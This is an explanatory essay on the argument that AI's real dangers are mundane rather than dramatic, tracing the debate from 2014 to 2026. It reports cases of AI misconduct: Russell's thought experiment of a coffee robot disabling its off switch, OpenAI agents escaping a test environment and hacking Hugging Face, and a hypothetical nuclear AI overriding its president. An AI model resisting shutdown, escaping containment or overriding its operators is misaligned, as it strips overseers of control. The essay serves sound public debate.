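# The argument that the real dangers of AI are mundane, not dramatic

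## What the argument says

Many people in public debate about AI, including critics of the industry and some of the field's best-known scientists, argue that its real dangers are mundane, not dramatic. They say governments, researchers and journalists should set aside dramatic risks, meaning sudden, large-scale catastrophes of the kind films show, above all an AI takeover or human extinction. The risks worth worrying about, in their view, are mundane ones, meaning harm from ordinary causes such as error, bias, negligence, surveillance or incentives for companies to cut corners.

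A clear example is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay in Scientific American by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Starting from HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator*, they ask why an AI would want to take over the world, and answer that it wouldn't. They argue that people expect it to because intelligence helped individual primates gain dominance and so reproduce. But intelligence, in their view, is only a means to a goal, and animals got their goals from evolution. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Even intelligent animals don't always seek dominance, they add, and female orangutans are an example.

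Zador and LeCun then argue that takeover scenarios "distract from the more mundane but far more likely risks" of AI. These include failures in life-critical systems, widening inequality, new modes of warfare, and job losses (they cite a prediction that AI may displace 47 percent of US jobs in the long run). At worst, they say, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but the robots would remain "under our command". So "mundane" in this essay means that a human being is to blame, however large the harm. Other writers have used the word differently, and the risks it covers have changed over the years.

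### Existential risk, superintelligence and misalignment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh follows Toby Ord in defining existential risk as the potential for outcomes that would drive humanity extinct or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive, and also presents broader definitions. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not meet Ord's definition, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would, even with few deaths. Many people use the term more loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found that both critics and people worried about the risk treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. They use "existential risk" to mean extinction because most of the debate is about that, and they distinguish two ways it could happen.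 People could cause it with AI, by accident or malice, for instance by engineering a pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2014. He included planning and persuasion among those tasks, so people who fear such a system doubt that anyone could simply switch it off. Artificial general intelligence is a weaker concept, meaning roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. One proposed route from there to superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which an AI that can improve its own intelligence becomes better at improving it, and the gains compound. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction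 term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. But people could lose control of a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and sets no intelligence threshold.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simple example in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the surviving record of the online exchange that followed the 2019 essay. A robot's only reward is one point for fetching coffee. With probability p, a person switches it off before it gets there, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and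 1 if it presses it, so pressing is the better plan for any p above zero, even though nobody programmed a survival instinct. The general name for this is instrumental convergence, which means that staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. In the example, he wants to add a penalty c for harming people, so that the robot presses only if p is greater than c. If c is large enough, it never presses. Russell answered that designers get such things wrong all the time, and pointed to LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had once maximized clicks and then had to stop. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thought they disagreed about whether people can handle misalignment, which he considered plausible but not certain. The point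 about evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* removes one reason to expect a takeover, but it does not address Russell's reason.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The dismissal often arrives in a single sentence, but it contains several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Dramatic scenarios are improbable.
2. Mundane harms are real and already happening.
3. Attention is limited, and attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms (the distraction claim).
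4. Warnings of catastrophe serve the AI industry.
5. Therefore attention should move from dramatic risks to mundane ones.

The science writer Philip Ball uses nearly all of the argument's premises. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that nobody asked where Hubinger's number came from. He names fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation among the dangers that need urgent laws. He reports a policy expert's suggestion that talk of extinction creates a smokescreen for these dangers, and adds that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology able to end civilization must be very powerful. Lennard (2026),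 in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, does not rely on the first premise. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes.

The second premise is the easiest to prove, but it does not prove the conclusion on its own. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the economist Daron Acemoglu for relying on it alone. Acemoglu had described in the Washington Post what existing AI does to jobs and how authoritarian states use it, and had then told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" without making any argument about superintelligence. Alexander compared this to climate change, which already contributes to wildfires, though nobody infers from this that it could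 not cause famine by 2100.

Biased hiring software barely changes the odds of an AI takeover. If anything, it might raise them a little, since a company that releases poorly checked systems today may do the same with stronger ones. Stix and Maas (2021) also note in *Bridging the Gap* that near-term problems are likely to affect how vulnerable society is to later dangers from advanced AI.

The conclusion therefore needs other support. How much attention a risk deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether extra effort would reduce it. The first premise casts doubt on the likelihood. Some sceptics instead doubt that the effort would be useful. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. One could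 also hold, on moral grounds, that people suffering now come first, however likely the risk is. Any of these claims could provide the missing support.

Proponents who give dramatic risks some weight also need to show that attention to those risks distracts from mundane harms. If misalignment research and rules against biased software draw on different people and budgets, cutting the research does not help people harmed by the software. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the idea that attention to one comes at the expense of the other.

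The fourth premise is the least necessary to the dismissal. It would matter a lot if the only evidence of danger were the word of executives with something to sell. But academics and civil society figures have signed the same warnings, and a self-interested warning can still be true. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. The premise can still suggest how a distraction might come about, if companies use talk of the future to delay rules now.

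### Six contrasts in one

"Dramatic or mundane" combines at least six different contrasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone found a similar problem with "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers were using to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Confusing these meanings has led to bad arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticized Bostrom's argument about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon.

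In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule humanity (reported in Korean in Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). That is a reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it doesn't rule out what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many small disruptions add up to an existential catastrophe.

**AI aims or human negligence.** In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) got out of a test environment and hacked the data platform Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the environment was "leaky and horribly designed", and he blamed the people who built it. Franzen (2026) also focuses on people in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he worries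 more about those who deliberately use AI to oppress and kill. Swoboda and colleagues examine the general argument that AI catastrophe requires some human failing, so fixing human failings is enough and AI takeover needs little study of its own. They object that any technological disaster can be traced to a human failing, so the premise doesn't help identify which failing to fix. Identifying it may require studying takeover.

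Jordan and LeCun both treat a scenario's resemblance to science fiction as a reason to doubt it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari agrees with them about the robots. In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, an interview with Gardels, he calls the cinema version "completely misleading". But the scenario he expects instead is still enormous. He expects "AI bureaucrats" inside armies, hospitals and schools to take over those systems from within, and he doubts that anyone could switch them all off.

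The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but as dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities.

**Irreversible or recoverable, and later or now.** Prunkl and Whittlestone warn against merging these two distinctions, since permanent damage need not come from future machines. They suggest that injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

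Five cases, placed on all six contrasts, show how poorly they line up:

| | Sudden or gradual | AI aims or human conduct | Familiar from film | Projected or documented | Irreversible or recoverable | Later or now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Gradual | Human negligence | No | Documented | Mostly recoverable | Now |
| Autonomous weapons | Sudden in use, gradual in spread | Human decision, sometimes error | Yes | Partly documented | Deaths final, societies usually recover | Now, with larger uses later |
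| AI-assisted pandemic | Sudden | Human malice or accident | Partly | Projected, from documented abilities | Could be either | Possibly soon |
| Financial cascade | Sudden, after a slow build-up | Human negligence and bad incentives | Rarely | Projected | Usually recoverable | Possibly soon |
| AI takeover | Usually sudden | AI aims, with human failure to stop them | Yes | Projected | Irreversible | Later |

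Some of these cells are open to dispute. The "later" entry for takeover agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But that judgment rested on evidence from before December 2025, which predates the Hugging Face break-in.

Only the top and bottom rows are consistent, with biased hiring software mundane in every column and takeover dramatic in every column. Writers who dismiss the dramatic dangers tend to contrast cases like these two, for which a single label causes no confusion. Autonomous weapons resemble *The Terminator*, yet Prunkl and Whittlestone list them with algorithmic bias as a standard "near-term" issue. A financial cascade, in which AI trading or lending systems fail together, would be sudden but wouldn't involve any aims of the machines' own, and society could usually recover unless other shocks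 had already weakened it.

An engineered pandemic is the hardest case for dismissing the dramatic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which scientists used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, and they think similar methods could work for pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. An engineered plague is a mundane risk if risks are classified by cause, since a person released it, but it may belong beside AI takeover if they are classified by outcome. The robot war in *Don't Fear the Terminator* has the same problem, because Zador and LeCun can classify it as mundane only by looking at who gives the orders.

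### Ranking and denying

Some people who dismiss dramatic risk accept that it exists but rank it lower. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who said in November 2026 that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but complained that it was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things, including jobs. Others deny the risk. LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The 2019 essay does some of both, ranking dramatic risk lower with "far more likely" and denying it with "it wouldn't."

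The two versions need different support. A denier doesn't need the distraction claim, because worrying about a danger that doesn't exist is a waste even when attention is plentiful. But he has to establish the first premise fully, and establishing it for takeover would still leave the engineered pandemic. A ranker like Mollick can concede that extinction is possible, but he needs the distraction claim to be true and a reason why the smaller or surer harm should come first. Evidence against one version may not affect the other. If an AI system resisted its operators' efforts to shut it down, that would weaken LeCun's position but hardly affect Mollick's. Data showing that interest in both kinds of risk rises together would weaken Mollick's position but hardly affect LeCun's.

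Writers sometimes shift between versions of the argument. In the 2019 debate, Zador called a focus on killer robots "a distraction from much more serious issues", then allowed that the robots might be a metaphor for every frightening result of the technology. If so, it is hard to say what he was dismissing. Ball's second article of autumn 2026 has a flat denial as its title, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. In the text, he argues that the real counter-argument lies in the framing of the debate, which he thinks the industry has captured, and not in "the numbers or probabilities". He may be right about the capture, but knowing who framed the debate does not tell us how likely people are to die from AI.

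## How the argument has been used since 2014

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk soon brought similar warnings to a much larger audience. The argument in its current form began as a reply to these three, first from engineers and science journalists. By 2026 politicians, medical ethicists and columnists on both left and right had used it too, and some of the dangers they called real were ones hardly anyone had mentioned in 2015.

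### Dumb machines and a crowded Mars

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI safety. Shortly before *Avengers: Age of Ultron* opened that May, *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence*, an article in Popular Science, advised readers to stop fantasizing about superintelligence, since the AI that hurts people "will be very, very dumb". The law professor Ryan Calo described a hypothetical lender's algorithm that turns down large numbers of applicants because they use a mostly African-American social network. The case worried him because courts usually compensate people by finding someone at fault, and if nobody intended any racism, there might be "a lot of victims without perpetrators". The article's other examples were the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 1,000 points in minutes;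 robots that topple onto factory workers; and software that Maryland already used to decide which parolees needed closer supervision. It concluded that "it's the boring stuff that requires attention", because such failures were bound to happen.

Calo and the roboticist Alan Winfield had both signed the January letter. Winfield told the magazine that AI safety had "nothing to do with preventing superintelligent AI from taking over the world". So in early 2015, a researcher could sign an appeal for AI safety and dismiss dramatic risk a few weeks later without seeming inconsistent.

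Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, made his remark about Mars in the same months, in an interview with the outlet Fusion, *The case against killer robots*, which Jezebel now hosts. Siegel (2015) shared the interview on the robotics site Robohub on February 27. Ng granted that overpopulation on Mars might one day kill people, but said nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought the same of AI that might "turn evil" in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He wasn't calling catastrophe impossible. His argument depends on how far off it is, since work that would be pointless 500 years ahead could be urgent ten years ahead.

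The remark became famous, and Ng kept changing its target. In a Quora answer, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he argued against worrying about "evil superintelligence". At a machine learning symposium, according to the Future of Life Institute, he was talking about general AI, and he moved the overcrowding from Mars to Alpha Centauri. In March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overcrowding on Mars at a San Francisco conference, but said he did foresee robots taking people's jobs. A robot can kill people without being superintelligent, or even generally intelligent, so a reason to think that superintelligence is centuries away doesn't show that armed robots are too.

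Ng told the conference that he didn't object to other people starting committees on killer robots, as long as he didn't have to join one. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the worry did harm. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016, she wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and a multitude of conferences, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination in the algorithms people already use. She added that the loudest voices on superintelligence belong to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat may be "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already face bias, the threats are here. Her observation about these men might explain why some people fear superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they are right to.

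By October 2016 one short article had put all the premises of the dismissal together. Hawking had just repeated his warning at the launch of a research center in Cambridge, and a reply in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, made these points against him:

- The techniques behind recent successes refined work from the 1980s, without any breakthrough in approach.
- The real dangers of AI "tend to be economic and social in nature", above all the loss of jobs.
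- Hype from the industry had overcome better judgment, and prophecies of doom brought researchers "generous funding".
- Anyone worried about humanity's future should focus on climate change and weapons of mass destruction, not "fanciful killer AI robots".

The same article imagines that an AI had controlled the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down at the arsenal and the power grid fails, which the AI takes for a Soviet attack. When the president orders it in a shaky voice to stand down, it infers that someone is coercing him and launches the missiles, ending humanity. The article counts this as human incompetence, like a faulty autopilot. But the AI overrides its operator and kills everyone, which is what Hawking was worried about. The only thing missing is malice, which Stuart Russell's coffee robot also lacked.

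IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later deliberately combined ordinary causes with extreme outcomes. It collected six worst cases, which it described as "far more mundane than those depicted in the movies" but just as dystopian. It also quoted the engineer Malcolm Murdock, who said that "AI doesn't have to be sentient to kill us all." The robot war that Zador and LeCun described in 2019 is another example of this combination.

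### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Musk, signed it within three days. The letter cited research including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models.

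On March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media, and had made them two years earlier. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

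The kind of mundane risk under discussion had changed since 2015, when Calo's example was an accident with nobody to blame. Gebru and colleagues blamed the companies that build and deploy AI systems, and wanted rules to hold them accountable for what their products do. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the builders to the software.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology he had helped to invent. The Oxford academics Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded on May 15 that people should recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems. A one-sentence statement on May 30 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind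 and Hinton (Goudarzi 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

A reply appeared the next day on the site of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether extinction was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic or a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, though it did not call extinction impossible. It also pointed out that the signatories weren't acting as if it were that urgent, since industry leaders who thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down their data centers. This second argument is better than the comparison with science fiction because it uses the signatories' own conduct as evidence. But it works only against people who expect the danger soon and could stop it by stopping their own work.

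*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, was the most prominent use of the argument that year. It gave two reasons why doomsday talk was harmful. The first was that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The second was that such talk lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial called for the coming British summit on AI safety to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk.

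*Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that the journal had dismissed the concerns "pretty summarily, without engagement", and sided on this point with the alarmed people it called "AGI Doomster Twitter". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, both associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected at greater length in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought Nature had misjudged the consequences of being wrong, because the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They compared the editorial with NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 over the protests of engineers who had predicted that its seals would fail in the cold.

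Price and Connelly then estimated how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. Commercial airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. They suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI able to threaten the species. They argued that Nature could not know that the real risk was lower, though they did not claim that it was higher. The numbers are rough, and a flight is hard to compare with the development of a technology. Still, the editorial had told people to stop talking about a risk, which takes more confidence than ranking it low. The objection does not refute Nature's point about who benefits from the talk.

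The two sides overlapped. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a statement reported in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. A working group whose position accompanied it held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention. In August the researchers Brauner and Chan (2023), who took the danger of extinction seriously, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that this was no reason to keep quiet about present harms. Headline writers were less conciliatory. New Scientist had earlier told its readers to "Forget rampant killer robots". Russon (2023) used the same formula that July in *Forget human extinction*, where the real danger was now people using AI to spread misinformation.

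### What the news covered

Nature described doomsday talk as "dominating debates about AI". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) partly tests that claim against news coverage. The researchers gathered English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and kept the 42,853 articles, from national outlets in 27 countries, whose text they could retrieve. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarize each negative effect. This produced 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles, which the researchers sorted into six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth, behind societal risks and risks to legal rights, content safety and people's thinking, in that order, and ahead of environmental risks.

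So the press, at least, wrote mostly about mundane harms, even in the year of the extinction statement. But because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could not retrieve nearly three quarters of the articles they sought, and the missing ones probably include some from influential newspapers. The count also gives a long front-page story about extinction no more weight than a passing mention of job losses. Even if executives did not dominate the news, they may have dominated government meetings.

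A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compared news coverage with the academic papers in the MIT Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks. Malicious use of AI ranked second in the news and third in the papers. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers, 46 percent of which mentioned it, and was more prominent in the news. Journalists focused more on harms with tangible effects on society, and researchers more on technical failures of AI systems.

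Media coverage of AI darkened after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared sentences about AI from before and after the release using frame semantics, a method that groups words by the kind of situation they call to mind. Sentences that evoke a warning made up a much larger share afterwards, and references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" that didn't specify the danger also became more common. This gives some support to critics who complain of vague alarm, although vague alarm isn't the same as talk of extinction. None of the three studies counts how often writers set one kind of risk against the other, so we can't tell from them how common the dismissal is.

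### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

On November 1, 2023, during Britain's AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. Harris said that people often call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and she agreed that they were profound and demanded global action. She then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens can no longer tell fact from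 fiction.

Harris's speech is milder than the dismissal because she did not set any risks aside. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and her announcements covered much of it. The United States would set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

She changed the meaning of "existential". Toby Ord calls a risk existential if it threatens humanity as a whole, permanently. Of her four examples, only the loss of democracy could come near that definition. The man who loses his healthcare may die as a result, but his death would not threaten humanity. Even the bioweapons in her speech, which "could endanger the lives of millions", would not meet Ord's definition unless they did far more harm than that. If the word covers anything that could ruin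 somebody's life, it no longer separates the two kinds of risk, and people need a new word for the distinction. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* uses the word in another sense. It rejects the catastrophic scenarios as science fiction but describes a danger from AI that is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because it bears on what it means to be human.

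### From Congress to Paris

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former video game developer who was the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, regularly made the argument in Washington. His article *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (May 16, 2023) opened with the dangers familiar from films and sensational news, "evil robots with red laser eyes" and a nuclear apocalypse started by sentient computers. A day later, The Washington Post profiled him and reported that he had made the point "many times". He considered data privacy, antitrust and AI's power to influence human behavior more important dangers. In Fox News' *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, he said that AI would not lead to "an army of evil robots rising to take over the world", but could still do society serious harm. In November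 2024, as chair of the House task force on AI, he told WTOP in *Road to Responsible AI* that the average American's idea of the worst AI could do came from a *Terminator* film.

Obernolte used the contrast to argue about how to regulate AI. He opposed a pause in development and thought existing agencies could handle the technology in their own sectors. He also said that nobody can write rules against a danger they don't understand. In July 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create a national framework for the most advanced AI systems, and its full name includes "Frontier Risk Oversight" and independent evaluation. He may still dismiss the idea of robots with laser eyes, as he did in 2023, but the bill covers the most powerful models themselves,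 which a concern about data privacy alone would hardly require.

Writers in other professions also dismissed the dramatic dangers. In medical ethics, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* warned in April 2024 that catastrophizing "sells too well" and distracts from the invented facts, privacy hazards and displaced creative work that AI already causes. The economist Amar Bhidé relied on the first premise in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, arguing that AI is more like telephones and vaccines, which developed slowly, than like nuclear weapons.

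At the AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was more interested in "AI opportunity" than in "AI safety", and that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Crawford had used the word "hand-wringing" nine years earlier, but she wanted people to stop worrying about superintelligence so that they could deal with discrimination. Vance instead warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised to keep American AI free from "ideological bias" (Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*).

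*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying that his position didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Still, his speech shows a political weakness in dismissing the dramatic dangers. Crawford and Gebru needed their audience to shift its attention from dramatic harms to mundane ones, but a government can stop worrying about the former and then decline to worry about the latter.

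### September 2026

The American right was making the argument before that autumn's panic began. In June the conservative site HotAir ran *AI Doomsday Warnings Distract from More Imminent AI Concerns* (Welborn, 2026), an extract from an article by Daniel Nuccio of the Brownstone Institute. Nuccio complained that people tell the public to be afraid without saying of what, and often without defining "AI". Navigation apps and shopping recommendations arguably count as AI, and people have lived with them for years. His earlier Washington Examiner article, *People, not computers, produce the real AI threat*, predicted "death by a thousand e-papercuts" instead of a robot apocalypse.

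On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake. He said researchers inside the labs could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

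In its 2023 reply, fast.ai asked why people who feared extinction didn't shut down their data centers. Coxon's explanation, that each company expects the others to continue, amounts to an answer.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was right, and estimated that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate got most of the attention, but readers can't check it. Hubinger was responsible for having such a plan, and his statement that Anthropic lacked one is easier to assess.

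Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for slower improvement of AI models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and for independent auditors to check the companies' safety standards. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported for the New York Times that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on social media. Musk's full response is the title of Brewster (2026), *'Dario is right'*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs, which rarely agree, all endorsed putting safety ahead of growth within nine hours.

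Replies came two days later, on September 14, with Lennard's article in The Intercept and Ball's first article. Wired also interviewed Gebru. Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious because they came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She raised the possibility that the alarm was hype to draw in investors, but noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest warnings. Her main charge, that the warnings are convenient for the executives, doesn't depend on share prices rising.

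In his October article, Ball was struck by how old the claims were, and traced them back to Bostrom's book and to Hawking. He asked why a junior researcher's posts had made such an impact when summits had already discussed the same dangers, and suggested that they may have been the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI. He also blamed the press for asking so little. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter only expressed shock. CNN did ask Coxon how extinction might happen, and he pointed to the recent break-in by OpenAI's model. Ball thought CNN should then have asked whether he had anything more than that.

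By 2026 the industry's position had changed more than the critics'. In 2023 executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction but kept building as fast as they could, which made the fast.ai reply persuasive. In 2026 they called for a slower pace, which would require some sacrifice from them if it happened, although making the call required much less.

### How killer robots became a real harm

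The journalist Kelsey Piper has noted that the argument's treatment of autonomous weapons has reversed. In the 2010s, "killer robots" was the standard name for the fantasy that people making the argument dismissed, but in 2026 they count autonomous weapons among the real harms from which the fantasy supposedly distracts people. In the subheading of Lennard's article, for example, participants in the apocalyptic debate are accused of asking people to ignore "data centers and AI war machines".

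Some critics had counted armed robots as a realistic danger from the beginning, so the reversal is less complete than it looks. In 2015 Popular Science described a drone that loses contact with its operators in the middle of a firefight, leaving the software to stop, retreat or carry on. If it carries on, it might shoot civilians or soldiers who are trying to surrender. Calo raised the legal problem that an officer answers for a subordinate's war crimes only if he had "effective control" over the subordinate, which an officer may not have over a machine. The magazine's concern was isolated killings for which nobody could be punished, not a robot uprising. *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard's 2017 reply to a speech by Musk, put autonomous weapons first in its list of "real, present-day problems", ahead of predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance.

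Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "killer robots", which can mean either a machine that turns on humanity or a weapon that selects its own targets because an army wants it to. Ng meant the first when he talked about AI turning evil. But in 2017, a group of 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban the second, lethal autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) presented Ng as less concerned than those leaders. It treated his joke about science fiction as an opinion on arms control, quoting his line that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

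By 2023 the concern about weapons had grown to include a catastrophic war. Nature's editorial, the best-known dismissal of AI doomsday that year, told people to stop talking about doomsday but warned that an arms race in military AI raised the risk of catastrophic conflict. It acknowledged that this was "doomsday, perhaps, but not of the sort much discussed". Such a war could kill enormous numbers of people. Nature counted it among today's risks because the arms race had already started, even though the war had not.

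Critics added other dangers to the list as AI made them possible. Popular Science, Ng and Howard wrote about lending, jobs, policing and weapons, but did not mention fake images or machine-written propaganda. By 2023 misinformation was in Russon's headline story, Obernolte's warnings and Harris's speech. Ball's list in 2026 includes deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images, and Lennard's includes data centers. Critics could hardly have documented these harms in 2015, when the technology behind them barely existed. But anyone who took the advice of that time literally and worried only about what AI was already doing would have had no reason to prepare for deepfakes.

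## The case for putting present harms first

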